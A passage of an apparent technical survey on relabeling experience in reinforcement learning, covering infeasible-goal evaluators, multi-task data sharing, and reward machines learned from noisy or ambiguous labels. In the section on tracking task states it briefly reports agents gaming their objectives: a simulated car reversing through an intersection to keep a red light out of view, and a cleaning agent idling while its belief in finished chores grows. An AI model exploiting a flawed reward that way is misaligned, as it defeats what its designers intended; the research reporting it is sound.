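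"Pertask" extends the "random" strategy of Andrychowicz and colleagues to training on many maps. The random strategy produces many unreached goals, which limited its performance in their robot tasks but are useful here because the evaluator also has to learn from failures.

The relabeled copies are accurate because the agent's move would have had the same result with an impossible target, and would still not have reached it. These games are deterministic, which rules out a bias towards lucky outcomes. Both strategies would largely avoid that bias anyway, since neither favors targets that the step happened to reach.

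The standard mixture takes two thirds of its targets from "episode" and one third from "pertask", then replaces a quarter of all targets with generated ones, giving 50% "episode", 25% "pertask" and 25% "generate". At the error rates above, only about 2% of the evaluator's training samples contain an infeasible target from the generator, and fewer than 1% contain a permanently infeasible one.

The generator needs different data because it should learn to propose only targets that the agent can reach. It proposed temporarily infeasible targets significantly more often when trained with "episode" or "pertask" than with "future". Zhao and colleagues therefore relabel each transition separately for the two networks and use "future" for the generator.

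### Fewer impossible plans, more success on new maps

The agents trained for 1.5 million steps on 50 maps of 12 by 12 squares. Zhao and colleagues then tested them on 80 new maps, some with less lava than the training maps and some with more. The evaluator had to recognize impossible targets on these unfamiliar maps. The agent always started without items, at the edge farthest from the monster. Zhao and colleagues trained each version of the agent 20 times.

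The 2024 version of the work isolates the effect of relabeling, because it trains Skipper's own estimator with different strategies and changes nothing else:

| Strategy for the estimator | Reachable targets | Infeasible targets | Success on new maps |
|---|---|---|---|
| "episode" only | accurate, especially nearby | large errors | mediocre |
| "pertask" only | poor nearby, better far away | better on temporarily infeasible ones | lowest |
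| "generate" only | poor | accurate on permanently infeasible ones | poor |
| mixtures with "episode" | accurate at all distances | smaller errors | significantly higher |

Recognizing impossible targets is not enough. With "pertask" alone, Skipper was fairly good at spotting temporarily infeasible targets but had the worst success rate, because it misjudged the short distances it relies on to choose its next move.

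The 2025 version adds the evaluator to the original Skipper as a separate network. This reduced errors on both types of infeasible target, and the agent pursued such targets less often and succeeded more often on new maps. This comparison is less controlled than the earlier one because the improved agent also has an extra network and a different way of learning distances.

The best mixture depended on the game. In SwordShieldMonster, where temporarily infeasible targets were the main problem, Skipper did best with equal parts of "episode" and "pertask". Zhao and colleagues also used a simpler game, RandDistShift, in which the agent picks up nothing and only has to cross the lava to a goal. It has no temporarily infeasible targets, and equal parts of "episode" and "generate" worked best.

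Zhao and colleagues ran the same tests with LEAP, a planner that commits to a whole sequence of subgoals. A single impossible subgoal ruins such a plan, while Skipper can fall back on its other targets. LEAP failed so often on the 12 by 12 version of SwordShieldMonster that they tested it on an 8 by 8 grid instead. The mixtures improved LEAP's success on new maps in both games, with a much larger gain in RandDistShift.

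### The cost for ordinary targets

With a fixed amount of training, every sample used on a distant or impossible target leaves one fewer for the nearby targets that matter most. The standard mixture halves the share of "episode" samples, but it reduces training on reachable targets by less than half because many of the other samples also have reachable targets. At the error rates above, about 92% of the generated samples do.

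"Generate" seemed to worsen Skipper's estimates for reachable targets, but it greatly improved LEAP's. Errors on reachable targets can also be dangerous, since an agent that wrongly rejects a safe target may turn to an impossible one. "Generate" also takes extra computation because it runs the generator to relabel each sample.

### Impossible next states

Infeasible targets can also corrupt value estimates directly. Dyna (1991) trains the agent on both real transitions and simulated ones from a learned model of the environment. If the model predicts an impossible next state, the agent has to extrapolate that state's value, and bootstrapping spreads any error to the values of real states.

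*Mitigating Value Hallucination in Dyna-Style Planning via Multistep Predecessor Models* (2024) calls this the hallucinated value hypothesis and reports experiments that support it. The paper proposes running the model backwards to predict which states could have come before a real one. The algorithm then updates the values of these imagined states towards the value of the real state, so it never uses imagined states' values to update those of real states.

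Zhao and colleagues keep the forward model and use the evaluator as a filter. They cancel an update if the evaluator gives the predicted next state less than a 5% chance of being one step away. This significantly improved Dyna's performance on its training maps in both games.

The evidence outside gridworlds is much weaker. Zhao and colleagues also added the evaluator to DreamerV2, an agent that learns from imagined trajectories, and tested it on Atari games. The gain was negligible after 100,000 steps. They suggest that DreamerV2's state representations were still changing too much for the evaluator to learn from, and that longer training might help, but they lacked the computing power to check.

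The method also assumes that the agent can tell when it has reached a target, which is harder in Atari than in the grid games. In the grid games, the agent simply compares two states. In Atari, DreamerV2's internal states almost never repeat exactly, so Zhao and colleagues had to write a similarity test based on the state descriptions and the predicted rewards and values. If such a test is too loose, it will count impossible targets as reached, and the evaluator will learn to accept them. Zhao and colleagues list the reliance on gridworlds among the work's main limitations.

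### Impossible starting points and impossible destinations

Unlike hindsight relabeling, which leaves out impossible goals, counterfactual experiences for reward machines (CRM) also trains on combinations of task state and position that can never occur.

A designer can safely remove CRM's impossible combinations because they are starting points whose values the agent never needs. An impossible target, however, is a destination that the planner compares with real ones whenever the generator proposes it. The evaluator therefore needs training data on impossible targets, even though the agent will never reach one.

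## Sharing one dataset among many tasks

An evaluator that has never trained on an impossible target can badly misjudge it. It can also misjudge ordinary actions it hasn't trained on when an algorithm relabels old data for a new task. A robot's recordings of opening doors and closing drawers can serve as data for both tasks, because the physics is the same and the algorithm can compute the new rewards. If the algorithm relabels every transition, regardless of outcome, each copy is a true sample. The value estimates can still be wrong, because the recordings may not contain the actions required for the new task.

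### A turn that nobody recorded

Suppose a warehouse robot has recorded many trips to its charging station, and its owner now wants it to deliver parcels to a shelf. At one junction, the robot always turned left, towards the charger. Turning left also leads to the shelf, but slowly, so it is worth 0.3. Turning right leads down a ramp that the robot cannot climb back up, so it is worth 0. Because no recording contains a right turn, a neural network has to estimate its value from similar situations, and it might estimate 0.8.

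With a discount factor of 0.9, the step into the junction then gets a target of 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 instead of 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27. The error comes from bootstrapping, since the recorded step and its new reward are both correct. More trips to the charger will repeat the error.

Taking the maximum over actions makes such errors worse. Suppose four unrecorded actions are all worth 0.3, and each guess is independently 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low with equal probability. The guesses are right on average, but the highest guess is 0.5 in 15 cases out of 16. In *Less Is More*, Sun and Wu (2023) give the same reason for overestimation: the policy maximizes estimated values, some of which are for actions outside the data.

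A robot still learning by acting would try turning right, get stuck and correct its estimate of that action's value. In offline reinforcement learning, the agent trains on a fixed dataset, so the error goes uncorrected. Data collected for a task usually show at least some of the actions the task needs, but relabeled data add states in which the agent was trying to do something else.

### Choosing tasks that suit a trajectory

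One remedy is to relabel each trajectory only with tasks on which it did well. HER does this for goals. *Generalized Hindsight for Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Pinto and Abbeel, 2020) extends it to other kinds of reward, such as a weighted mix of speed and energy use.

Picking the task with the highest return doesn't work, because an easy task with large rewards would get almost every trajectory. Their main rule, AIR, uses rank instead:

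1. Draw a number of candidate tasks at random.
2. For each candidate, compute the return that the new trajectory and a set of recent trajectories would have earned.
3. Relabel the new trajectory with the task on which it beats the largest share of the recent ones.

If a trajectory earns 90 on an easy task where most others earned 95, and 10 on a hard task where most others earned 2, AIR picks the hard task. A faster variant takes the trajectory's return on each task, subtracts the return predicted by the agent's value function, and picks the task with the largest difference.

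Li and colleagues tested both rules in five simulated environments, with ten runs each. Agents trained with either rule learned faster and reached higher final performance than agents trained with no relabeling or with random relabeling. Both rules also outperformed HER in the two environments where it applied. In one of these, a point has to reach a goal while avoiding an obstacle. When the point takes a curved path, AIR relabels the path with a task that has an obstacle inside the curve, which makes the detour a good solution. HER can change only the goal, not the obstacle.

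These results show that relabeling with a few well-chosen tasks can work better than relabeling with random ones. The experiments could not test whether selection also beats relabeling with every task, because the tasks formed a continuous range.

Eysenbach, Geng and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting History with Inverse RL*, derive a similar rule from inverse reinforcement learning, which infers what an agent was trying to do from how it behaved. Their method, HIPI, draws the new task from the distribution

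p(task | trajectory) ∝ p(task) · exp(return − log Z(task)).

Here log Z is the best achievable return for the task, including a bonus for varied actions. Suppose a trajectory earns 8 on task A, where log Z is 10, and 3 on task B, where log Z is 3.5. If the tasks are equally common, HIPI picks B with 82% probability. Without log Z, it would pick A more than 99% of the time.

Eysenbach and colleagues prove that this relabeling brings the joint distribution of tasks and trajectories at least as close to the ideal as the original labels did. Some tasks may still lack good data, since a task that suits none of the trajectories will be assigned few of them.

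HER's choice of the final state is a special case of HIPI. Selecting by return can also favor lucky trajectories. For single transitions, however, HIPI uses the estimated value of the state and action instead of the return, so the outcome of that step does not directly affect the choice.

In meta-reinforcement learning, the agent has to infer an unknown task from a batch of experience. Packer, Abbeel and Gonzalez (2021), in *Hindsight Task Relabelling*, point out that a task chosen to suit one trajectory can be highly suboptimal for the rest of the batch. One of their solutions is to take the whole batch from a single trajectory.

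### Updating every goal at once

When the set of goals is finite, an algorithm can avoid the choice by updating all of them after each step. The usual objection is the cost, because a network that takes the goal as an input has to run once for every goal. *Goal-Conditioned Agents that Learn Everything All at Once* presents a method called LEO, whose network takes only the state and outputs a value for every combination of action and goal. For each transition, it computes the target

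r(s′, g) + γ max Q(s′, a′, g)

for all goals g in parallel. With 512 goals, LEO ran only 34% slower than learning about one goal at a time. Making 512 relabeled copies of each transition was 264 times slower than LEO.

The main test was Craftax, a survival game that generates a new world for every episode. HER assumes that each goal has a success-or-failure reward and that each state achieves exactly one goal. The second assumption fails in Craftax, where an agent can hold five pieces of wood, own a stone pickaxe and stand beside a furnace all at once. Goals that specify an exact state would also be useless, because the agent never sees the same world twice. The strongest version of HER in this setting copied each trajectory twice, once with a random goal and once with a goal the agent had achieved.

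LEO clearly outperformed HER on the full game, averaged over all 512 goals and five runs, but did worse on a simpler version with 136 goals. It was also often weaker on easy goals, probably because one network had to handle every goal without receiving the agent's current goal as input.

Dual LEO adds a second network that does take the goal as an input. In one variant, the agent chooses actions using a weighted average of the two networks' values, with 30% of the weight on LEO. LEO learned early to collect a first piece of coal, but succeeded only occasionally. Those successes gave the second network examples to learn from, and it became much better at this goal. Without LEO, the second network never learned it. Another variant, which uses LEO to guide a PPO agent, had the best final results on both versions of the game.

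The first variant of Dual LEO still rarely achieved hard goals. After a billion steps on the full game, it collected coal in 57% of attempts and iron in 1%, and it almost never achieved the goals deeper in the game.

Updating every goal avoids HER's bias towards lucky outcomes but doesn't solve the problem of missing actions. LEO's values often diverged until the researchers restricted them to the range from 0 to 1, which contains every possible return in this game. They attribute the divergence to highly off-policy data. These limits stop the values from growing without bound, but an unrecorded action worth 0 could still get an estimate of 0.8. Because the agent keeps acting, it can discover such mistakes.

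LEO needs a list of goals short enough to fit in the network's output. In the robot maze experiments, the goals were points on a grid covering the floor. LEO outperformed all the baselines in the smaller of two mazes and roughly matched the best ones in the larger. When computing rewards for every goal takes too much computation, the algorithm can update a random subset. Dual LEO performed almost as well when it updated only about 60% of the goals at each step.

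### When more data made a robot worse at jumping

Offline methods usually prevent overestimation by keeping the policy close to the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) does this by lowering the values of actions that are rare in the data. But if most of the data come from other tasks, this pulls the policy towards behavior suited to those tasks.

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Data Sharing for Multi-Task Offline Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrated the problem with a simulated two-legged robot that learned to run forward, run backward and jump. They trained CQL on each task's own data, then on all the data with correctly recomputed rewards. Divergence measures how far the recorded actions are from those of a policy trained only on the task's own data:

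| Data | Return, own data | Return, all data | Divergence, own data | Divergence, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed quality for all tasks | 1,300 | 1,113 | 3.9 | 13.0 |
| Mediocre for all tasks | 285 | 748 | 5.5 | 14.4 |
| Expert jumping, weaker running | 927 | 781 | 2.2 | 15.8 |
| Jumping task in the row above | 1,575 | 885 | 3.1 | 27.5 |

In the last case, the robot had 5,000 expert transitions for jumping and about 141,000 weaker ones for running. Sharing the data reduced its jumping performance by almost half. But when all the data were mediocre, sharing more than doubled the average return even though divergence also rose, so divergence alone does not determine whether sharing helps.

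A lower bound on the return of the learned policy π shows what else matters:

J(π) ≥ J(β) − c/(1 − γ)² · E[√(D(π, β) / n(s))] + α/(1 − γ) · D(π, β)

J is the true return, β is the average behavior in the data, D is the divergence between π and β, and n(s) is the number of samples from state s. The constant α sets how strongly the method keeps π close to β, and c is another constant. Relabeling raises n(s), which reduces the sampling error in the middle term. But it can also raise D, and it lowers J(β) if the new data contain poor behavior for the task. For jumping, the dataset grew 29-fold and the divergence about ninefold. The extra data could have reduced the sampling error if they had covered the states a jumping robot visits, but running data mostly cover other states.

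### Conservative data sharing

To decide which data to share, Yu and colleagues use the conservative value estimate Q̂, which includes the penalty for unusual actions. Their rule, conservative data sharing (CDS), adds a transition from another task to the data for task i if

Q̂(s, a, i) ≥ the kth percentile of Q̂ in task i's own data.

The algorithm repeats this test as its estimates improve. The test uses the state and action but not the next state, so it does not keep a transition just because the result was lucky.

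An earlier version shared a transition only if sharing it reduced the divergence. This was too strict, and agents trained with it never reached the goal in three of four maze experiments. The full rule allows some extra divergence to get more and better data.

The table compares CDS with the alternatives. The first two rows give returns, and the others give success rates. The maze results are for data split among the goals regardless of relevance.

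| Task | Own data | All data | HIPI | CDS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running and jumping, average | 927 | 781 | 975 | 1,014 |
| Jumping only | 1,575 | 885 | 1,604 | 1,418 |
| Doors and drawers | 33.4% | 59.4% | 32.8% | 70.1% |
| Medium maze | 21.6% | 22.9% | 8.6% | 36.7% |
| Large maze | 13.3% | 16.7% | 1.3% | 22.8% |
| Grasping and placing from images | 60.8% | 66.4% | 71.1% | 74.8% |

CDS had the best average in every domain shown. It prevented most of the damage to jumping, but it didn't improve on the robot's own expert data. HIPI did well at jumping and poorly in the mazes, so assigning data to the most suitable task did not work reliably when the agent could not collect more.

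CDS assumes that all tasks share the same transition kernel. It also needs a reward function for each task, which is a problem if people have to assign the rewards by hand.

### Calling every unknown reward zero

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2022) followed up with *How to Leverage Unlabeled Data in Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Their method, unlabeled data sharing (UDS), gives every transition without a reward label the lowest possible reward, which they set to zero. Many of these labels are wrong, so they deliberately accepted bias in exchange for more data.

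The bias is harmless if the labeled transitions are a random sample of the whole dataset. If one transition in ten has a label, a true reward of 1 appears as 0.1 on average everywhere, and the ranking of policies stays the same. Uneven labeling can change the ranking. Suppose route A gives a reward of 0.5 per transition and half its transitions have labels, while route B gives a reward of 1 but only a tenth of its transitions have labels. Their average rewards will appear as 0.25 and 0.1, so the agent will prefer the worse route. Adding more unlabeled data from route B would lower its apparent reward further.

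Yu and colleagues prove a bound that contains both the reward bias and the sampling error. The bias grows in proportion to the effective length of the task, 1/(1 − γ), while the sampling error grows with its square. Extra data are therefore most likely to help, despite the bias, in long tasks with few labels.

They tested this on a simulated one-legged robot with 10,000 labeled transitions and about a million unlabeled ones. The scores are averages over ten runs:

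| Labeled data | Unlabeled data | Labeled only | Zero rewards | Zero rewards with CDS | True rewards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| expert | random | 77.1 | 78.8 | 82.1 | 86.1 |
| expert | medium | 77.1 | 64.8 | 78.1 | 64.6 |
| expert | expert | 77.1 | 108.4 | 106.1 | 112.3 |
| medium | random | 28.7 | 9.9 | 33.2 | 38.9 |
| medium | expert | 28.7 | 106.7 | 108.9 | 107.5 |
| random | medium | 9.6 | 47.1 | 63.5 | 69.8 |
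| random | expert | 9.6 | 95.9 | 101.2 | 102.8 |

Labeling the unlabeled data with zero rewards beat using only the labeled data in five of the seven cases. The two failures had different causes. With expert labeled data and medium unlabeled data, the score fell to about 65 even with the true rewards, so the wrong labels did not cause the drop. With medium labeled data and random unlabeled data, true rewards raised the score to 38.9 while zero rewards lowered it to 9.9, which suggests reward bias. Selecting the unlabeled data with CDS fixed both failures.

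The last row looks surprising because the robot became almost an expert from random labeled data and expert data with useless labels. This is probably because CQL keeps the policy close to the data, nearly all of which came from an expert. This is closer to imitation than to learning correct values.

In a medium-sized maze, zero rewards raised the score from 17.2 to 82.7, close to the 83.1 with true rewards. Zero was the correct label for most of these transitions, since the agent receives a reward only at the goal. Using a network to predict the missing rewards gave a score of 0. Yu and colleagues suggest that the network had too few labels to generalize from, and that the policy exploited its overestimates. On a door-closing task, however, reward prediction succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 12% for zero rewards and 54% for zero rewards with CDS.

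*Leveraging Unlabeled Data Sharing through Kernel Function Approximation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024) extends the theoretical case for unlabeled data to a more general class of value functions.

### Refining a dataset with a reward machine

A reward machine can help select data for a single task with several stages. Sun and Wu used one for a robot arm that has to open a microwave, move a kettle, turn on a light and slide open a cabinet. Their machine records which of these events have happened and in what order, which takes 65 task states. The method works as follows:

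1. Run the machine over each recorded trajectory, and cut the trajectory wherever a new event occurs. Discard any piece that ends without one.
2. Group the pieces by the event before them and the event that ends them.
3. Choose the order of events with the most data, measured by the product of the group sizes.
4. Keep the pieces that fit this order, and within each group only the shortest ones.
5. Relabel each piece with the task state it would have in the chosen order.

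For one dataset, this reduced 136,345 transitions to 22,682. Sun and Wu then trained IQL, an offline method that avoids bootstrapping from unrecorded actions. The robot completed 3.24 of the four subtasks on average, compared with 1.60 for IQL trained on the original data.

The robot tended to move the kettle first because it was closer, but the original data had no recording of it opening the microwave after that. IQL could not make up for the missing action by avoiding overestimated ones. The chosen order put the microwave first, so the robot never needed that action.

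The comparison does not isolate relabeling, since the refined method also changed the data, the rewards and the network's inputs. A second dataset gives better evidence that relabeling mattered. None of its trajectories completed all four subtasks, so every example of finishing the last subtask came from a trajectory that had skipped an earlier one. Only relabeling could place these examples in the final stage. With this dataset, the robot completed 3.03 subtasks on average and sometimes all four.

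Relabeling in this way can pair a piece of a trajectory in which the microwave stayed closed with a task state in which the robot has already opened it. The network then has to generalize from a closed microwave to an open one, which is safe only if the open door does not get in the way. In a less predictable kitchen, keeping only short, successful pieces would also favor lucky outcomes, as HER does.

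## Wrong event labels and wrong reward machines

Sun and Wu cut their kitchen recordings wherever the reward machine registered an event. If a detector had signaled too early that the microwave was open, the cut would have been in the wrong place. Every use of a reward machine depends on its event detectors, but counterfactual updates depend on them more because they use each label once for every task state.

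### One false "coffee"

In the office task where the agent has to deliver both coffee and mail, the reward machine has four non-terminal states: carrying nothing, coffee, mail, or both. Suppose the agent walks down an empty corridor carrying nothing, and the detector wrongly reports coffee. CRM uses this label in the updates for all four states. The label has no effect in the two states where the agent already has coffee, but in the other two the machine wrongly moves ahead, from "nothing" to "coffee" and from "mail" to "both".

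Suppose the agent's next square is three steps from the office, or eleven if it has to fetch coffee on the way. With a discount factor of 0.9, the correct target for this step in the "mail" state is 0.9¹¹, or about 0.31. The false label makes the target 0.9³, or about 0.73. With a learning rate of 0.5, one false label raises a correct estimate from 0.31 to 0.52, even if the agent has never carried mail.

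If the detector makes this mistake on a fraction e of such steps, the average target is

(1 − e) · 0.31 + e · 0.73,

which is about 0.36 for e = 0.1. Plain Q-learning would get the same average from steps it took while carrying mail. For any given square, task state and action, relabeling therefore leaves the expected error unchanged. This assumes that both algorithms take their rewards from the machine, and that the detector errs equally often in every task state. If a full cup blocked the robot's camera, relabeling would carry the error rate for empty hands over to full ones.

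Relabeling does change how the errors are grouped. Suppose the detector falsely reports a broken decoration on one in ten visits to some square. This label matters in all four task states, because a broken decoration always ends the episode. Plain Q-learning takes four visits to update all four entries, while CRM updates them all from one visit. Both make 0.4 wrong updates on average, but the chance that all four are wrong is 1 in 10,000 for plain Q-learning and 1 in 10 for CRM.

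These bursts of errors average out in a table with a small learning rate, but in a neural network, four errors in the same direction push the shared weights the same way. Comparing the task states would not expose the mistake, since all four would contain it. These conclusions follow from the update rule, not from experiments.

A false label also leaves the machine in the wrong task state for later steps, which affects how the agent acts. If the machine wrongly records that the agent has coffee, the agent will walk to the office without any. The wrong state does not affect CRM's updates, because they cover every task state regardless of which one the machine is in.

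Such mistakes can be common even with a good detector. Parac and colleagues give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time, on a grid where two of the 108 squares have coffee. Because so few squares have coffee, a report of coffee is correct only 65% of the time. An agent that goes to the office after one such report therefore succeeds 65% of the time. Without discounting, CRM would still estimate the value as 1, because its estimate describes an agent that really has coffee. A learner that used the rewards it actually received could learn the lower value, 0.65.

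### Tracking the task state with poor detectors

One remedy is to keep a probability for each task state instead of a single guess. *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* (Li, Chen et al., 2024) compares several ways of tracking the task state. In its simplest example, a robot has to dig up gold and take it to a depot, but it cannot reliably tell gold from worthless iron pyrite. It has only an estimate of the probability that each cell contains gold.

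- The naive tracker accepts any event with a probability of at least 50%. One pyrite cell has an estimate of 60%, so the robot often digs there and goes straight to the depot.
- Independent belief updating treats every report as new evidence. If the robot digs in a cell with an estimate of 30%, its belief that it has gold is 30% after one attempt, 51% after two and 83% after five. But the cell either contains gold or does not, so the true probability stays at 30%. The robot learns to dig in the same cell repeatedly.
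- Temporal dependency modeling takes into account that repeated reports are linked. In this example, it counts only the first attempt in each cell, and the robot learns to dig in several different cells.

The same failures appeared in larger simulations. In one, a car with only a forward-facing camera had to drive through an intersection with a traffic light. With the naive tracker, it often ran the red light by reversing through the intersection, which kept the light out of its view. In another, an agent had to make sure that a kitchen was clean. With independent updating, it often stayed in the foyer while its belief that the chores were done kept rising.

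In these larger tasks, temporal dependency modeling used a neural network to predict the task state from the whole history, and it performed almost as well as an agent with perfect labels. But the network first had to train on 2,000 episodes with correct labels and task states, which a designer may not have.

Linked errors are also worse for counterfactual updates. If a detector always reports coffee at a certain square, then e = 1 at that square, and the estimate in the mail example settles at 0.73 instead of 0.36.

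Li and colleagues trained most of their agents with PPO, so these experiments did not test relabeling. The earlier *Noisy Symbolic Abstractions for Deep RL* (Li, Chen and Vaezipoor, 2022) is more relevant. According to Parac and colleagues, it combined such trackers with QRM, which updates every task state. It also favored predicting the task state over interpreting each event separately.

Someone may also falsify labels on purpose. *Adversarial Attacks to Reward Machine-based Reinforcement Learning* (Nodari, 2023) studies how such tampering can degrade agents that had already learned to perform well.

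### Learning a machine from noisy labels

If the agent also has to learn the machine, an algorithm that insists on explaining every recorded episode will add task states and transitions to account for detector errors. Parac and colleagues address this with Prob-IRM, which lets the machine leave some episodes unexplained:

1. For every step, record the probability that each event occurred.
2. Turn each episode into ten definite versions by drawing every event at random with its recorded probability. Remove steps without events, and then immediate repetitions.
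3. Give each distinct version a weight that grows with how often it was drawn. Adjust the weights so that successes, failures and unfinished episodes have equal influence.
4. Search for the machine that minimizes its own length plus the total weight of the versions it gets wrong.
5. Train a policy with PPO, using the environment state and the probabilities of the task states as inputs.
6. After each episode, compare the machine's prediction with how the episode really ended. If the average error is too high, search for a better machine and start the policy afresh.

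In the last step, the threshold corresponds to a probability of about 55% for the true outcome. The comparison requires the agent to know for certain whether it succeeded, failed or ran out of time. Prob-IRM therefore has one reliable signal that does not come from the detectors.

As a policy improves, it stops producing failures, so the recent data may no longer include examples of what the agent must avoid. Prob-IRM also generates examples from its current machine, which keeps rare but valid cases in the data.

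The main experiments added noise to the detector for the first event in the task, or to two detectors when either event could come first. A reported event was correct 100%, 90% or 80% of the time. The comparisons were ISA, an earlier method that learns machines but assumes perfect labels, and PPO with a recurrent network as memory:

| Task | Prob-IRM | ISA | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office: coffee | matched a correct hand-written machine at all noise levels | good only without noise | no consistent success |
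| Office: coffee and mail | matched it at all noise levels | good only without noise | failed |
| Office: four places in order | succeeded at 100% and 90%, worse at 80% | good only without noise | failed |
| Water world: three colors in order | close to a correct machine at all levels | good only without noise | slower |
| Water world: four colors in order | succeeded at all levels | failed even without noise | no progress |

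Parac and colleagues attribute ISA's failure on the last task to their training setup, which gave ISA many conflicting examples at once and made its search time out. The failure therefore does not show that ISA cannot handle four colors.

With 80% accuracy, Prob-IRM learned to visit up to three places in order, but did worse with four and much worse with five. Parac and colleagues explain that error-free examples of success become exponentially rarer as tasks get longer. If each required event had an independent 80% chance of being reported correctly, 51% of three-event successes would have correct labels, but only 33% of five-event successes would. The search also took longer. For four places at 80% accuracy, it took up 27% of the total running time on average, and as much as 75%.

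In one experiment, the learned machine did better than the correct one. All the detectors relevant to the coffee task were noisy, so each step slightly raised the estimated probability that the agent had already fetched and delivered the coffee. With the correct machine, this estimate could grow large enough to end the episode early. It grew more slowly with the learned machine because of that machine's structure.

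Parac and colleagues also replaced the artificial noise with classifiers trained on 1,000 random episodes. The classifiers' average F1 scores, which combine missed events and false alarms into a number between 0 and 1, ranged from 0.59 for decorations to 0.95 for mail. Neither the correct reward machine nor the one Prob-IRM learned led to an optimal policy, but Prob-IRM performed only slightly worse than the correct machine.

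The first version of the method had a clearer limit. In *Learning Robust Reward Machines from Noisy Labels*, Parać, Nodari and colleagues (2024) tested a single noisy detector that was correct only half the time. When all the relevant detectors were that inaccurate, training did not finish within 24 hours. They put the practical limit at about 75% accuracy when all the relevant detectors are noisy.

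Prob-IRM uses independent belief updating, so its beliefs can inflate like the gold digger's. In the 99% example, an agent that stays at the coffee machine goes from 65% to 96% certainty after three reports, although the last two add no information. Parac and colleagues say this had little effect in their experiments.

The method also loses its convergence guarantee when it leaves episodes unexplained. In a constructed example where the agent may visit either of two places, the search alternates forever between two machines that each accept only one of the places. But the switches become much rarer in the long run, and the hundredth would need about 500 million new episodes.

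These results show that an agent can often learn a useful reward machine from poor labels. Prob-IRM does not relabel experience, so the results do not measure how well counterfactual updates would work with that machine.

### Two machines that fit the same episodes

Even with perfect labels, the data may fit more than one machine. Joint inference of reward machines and policies (JIRP), the method of Xu and colleagues that TCIRL adapted, uses counterfactual updates while it is still inferring the machine. It trains on the environment's reward for the agent's actual task state and on the current machine's predicted reward for every other task state. With ten task states, nine of every ten training rewards are predictions.

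JIRP runs the same loop as TCIRL, but checks its reward machine against rewards instead of markers. Suppose it has stored the two routes from the coffee example, on a grid where coffee and office are the only events. Two reward machines of the same size fit both routes. Machine A gives a reward at the office if the agent has been to the coffee machine. Machine B gives one there if the agent has taken an even number of steps without any event.

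| Route | Events | Real reward | Machine A | Machine B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By way of the coffee machine | coffee, none, none, office | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Straight to the office | none, office | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bump into a wall, then straight to the office | none, none, office | not tried | 0 | 1 |
| Coffee machine twice, then the office | coffee, none, coffee, none, none, office | not tried | 1 | 0 |

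The two machines are hard to tell apart. Unless the agent bumps into a wall, every route from this starting square to the office has an even number of steps. Machine B therefore gives the right reward for any route without a bump that passes the coffee machine at most once.

Suppose JIRP has picked machine B, and the agent walks straight to the office. JIRP uses the real reward of 0 to update the actual task state, "odd". It also makes a counterfactual update for "even", with a predicted reward of 1. So the agent learns to value a history it has never tried. If there is a wall next to the starting square, bumping into it first seems to the agent to be worth 0.9², or 0.81, compared with 0.73 for fetching the coffee.

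This error will not last long, because it gives the agent a reason to try the route with the bump. When the agent receives no reward, JIRP will store the episode and look for another machine. The error in the last row can persist longer because Machine B predicts no reward after two visits to the coffee machine, so the agent will discover the mistake only if it tries that route through random exploration. Relabeling speeds up the test of an overoptimistic guess, but it can delay the test of an overpessimistic one by teaching the agent to avoid the route that would reveal the error.

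Xu and colleagues prove that JIRP converges to an optimal policy with probability 1 if its episodes are long enough. Their bound on the length is

2^(|M| + 1) · (|A| + 1) − 1,

where |M| is the number of environment states and |A| is the number of states in the true machine. For the coffee task, with 108 squares and three machine states including the end, this is about 10³³ steps. The experiments used episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps and a faster search without the guarantee, but JIRP still learned optimal policies.

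In one experiment, a car had to reach its destination while obeying right-of-way rules. It had to stop for exactly one time unit at intersections on ordinary roads and not stop on priority roads. JIRP learned to do this within 100,000 steps, while two methods without a reward machine still received almost no reward after two million. In a typical run, the reward machine JIRP learned differed from the true one but gave the same rewards for every history that could occur on that map.

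Such differences do no harm until the environment changes. Parac and colleagues describe an office that the agent can enter only after passing the coffee machine. The smallest reward machine that fits the data rewards any arrival at the office and omits the coffee step. If someone opened a second door to the office, this reward machine would reward the agent for arriving without coffee.

### Inferring a machine from behavior

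Sometimes the learner sees another agent's behavior but not its rewards. In *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Optimal Policies*, Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2025) worked out how much that behavior reveals about the reward machine. They assume that the learner knows the environment, the events and the probability that the other agent takes each action after every event history up to some length. The other agent acts optimally but with some randomness, so these probabilities show how strongly it prefers each action.

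Their method relies mainly on one inference: if the agent behaves differently in the same place after two histories, those histories must lead to different task states. A SAT solver then finds the smallest machine that assigns the histories in each such pair to different states, and a second step finds rewards that make the observed behavior optimal.

The learner can recover the machine only up to policy equivalence. Two machines are policy-equivalent in an environment if they lead to the same optimal behavior there. Shehab and colleagues prove that histories of length |S| · n² are enough to find an equivalent machine, where |S| is the number of environment states and n is an upper limit on the number of task states. For an agent patrolling four rooms on a 16-square grid, this length is 256. Histories of length six were enough in the experiment, and the solver found only the true machine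 with its task states in different orders.

A task with a prohibition was harder to identify. A robot had to arrange blocks in configuration a and then b, without passing through configuration d. Success gave a reward of 1 on every step from then on. Passing through d gave 0.2 once and nothing afterwards. After either outcome, the robot's actions made no difference to its reward, so it acted completely at random, and its behavior was the same after success as after failure.

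The solver found more than 1,000 machines with four task states that fit the robot's behavior. A machine with three states also fit, because the robot's later behavior did not distinguish the two endings. *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories* (2026) studies a harder version of the problem, in which the learner does not see the events either, and again finds that several machines can explain the same policy.

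If an algorithm relabels data with a reward machine that is policy-equivalent to the true one, the optimal policy will be the same as long as the environment doesn't change. The values may differ, since different rewards can lead to the same behavior. In a building with a different layout, the behavior could differ too.

### A forgotten decoration

A designer who writes the machine by hand avoids these ambiguities but can make other mistakes, as can a language model that translates instructions into a machine. Suppose the instruction is to fetch coffee and deliver it without breaking a decoration, but the machine omits the rule about decorations from the delivery stage. The agent still fails if it steps on a decoration before it has the coffee, but afterwards it can step on one and continue the task.

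Suppose the shortest way from the coffee machine to the office takes four steps and crosses a decoration, while the way around takes eight. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two routes have these values:

| Route with coffee | Machine as intended | Machine as written |
|---|---|---|
| Four steps, over the decoration | 0 | 0.73 |
| Eight steps, around it | 0.48 | 0.48 |

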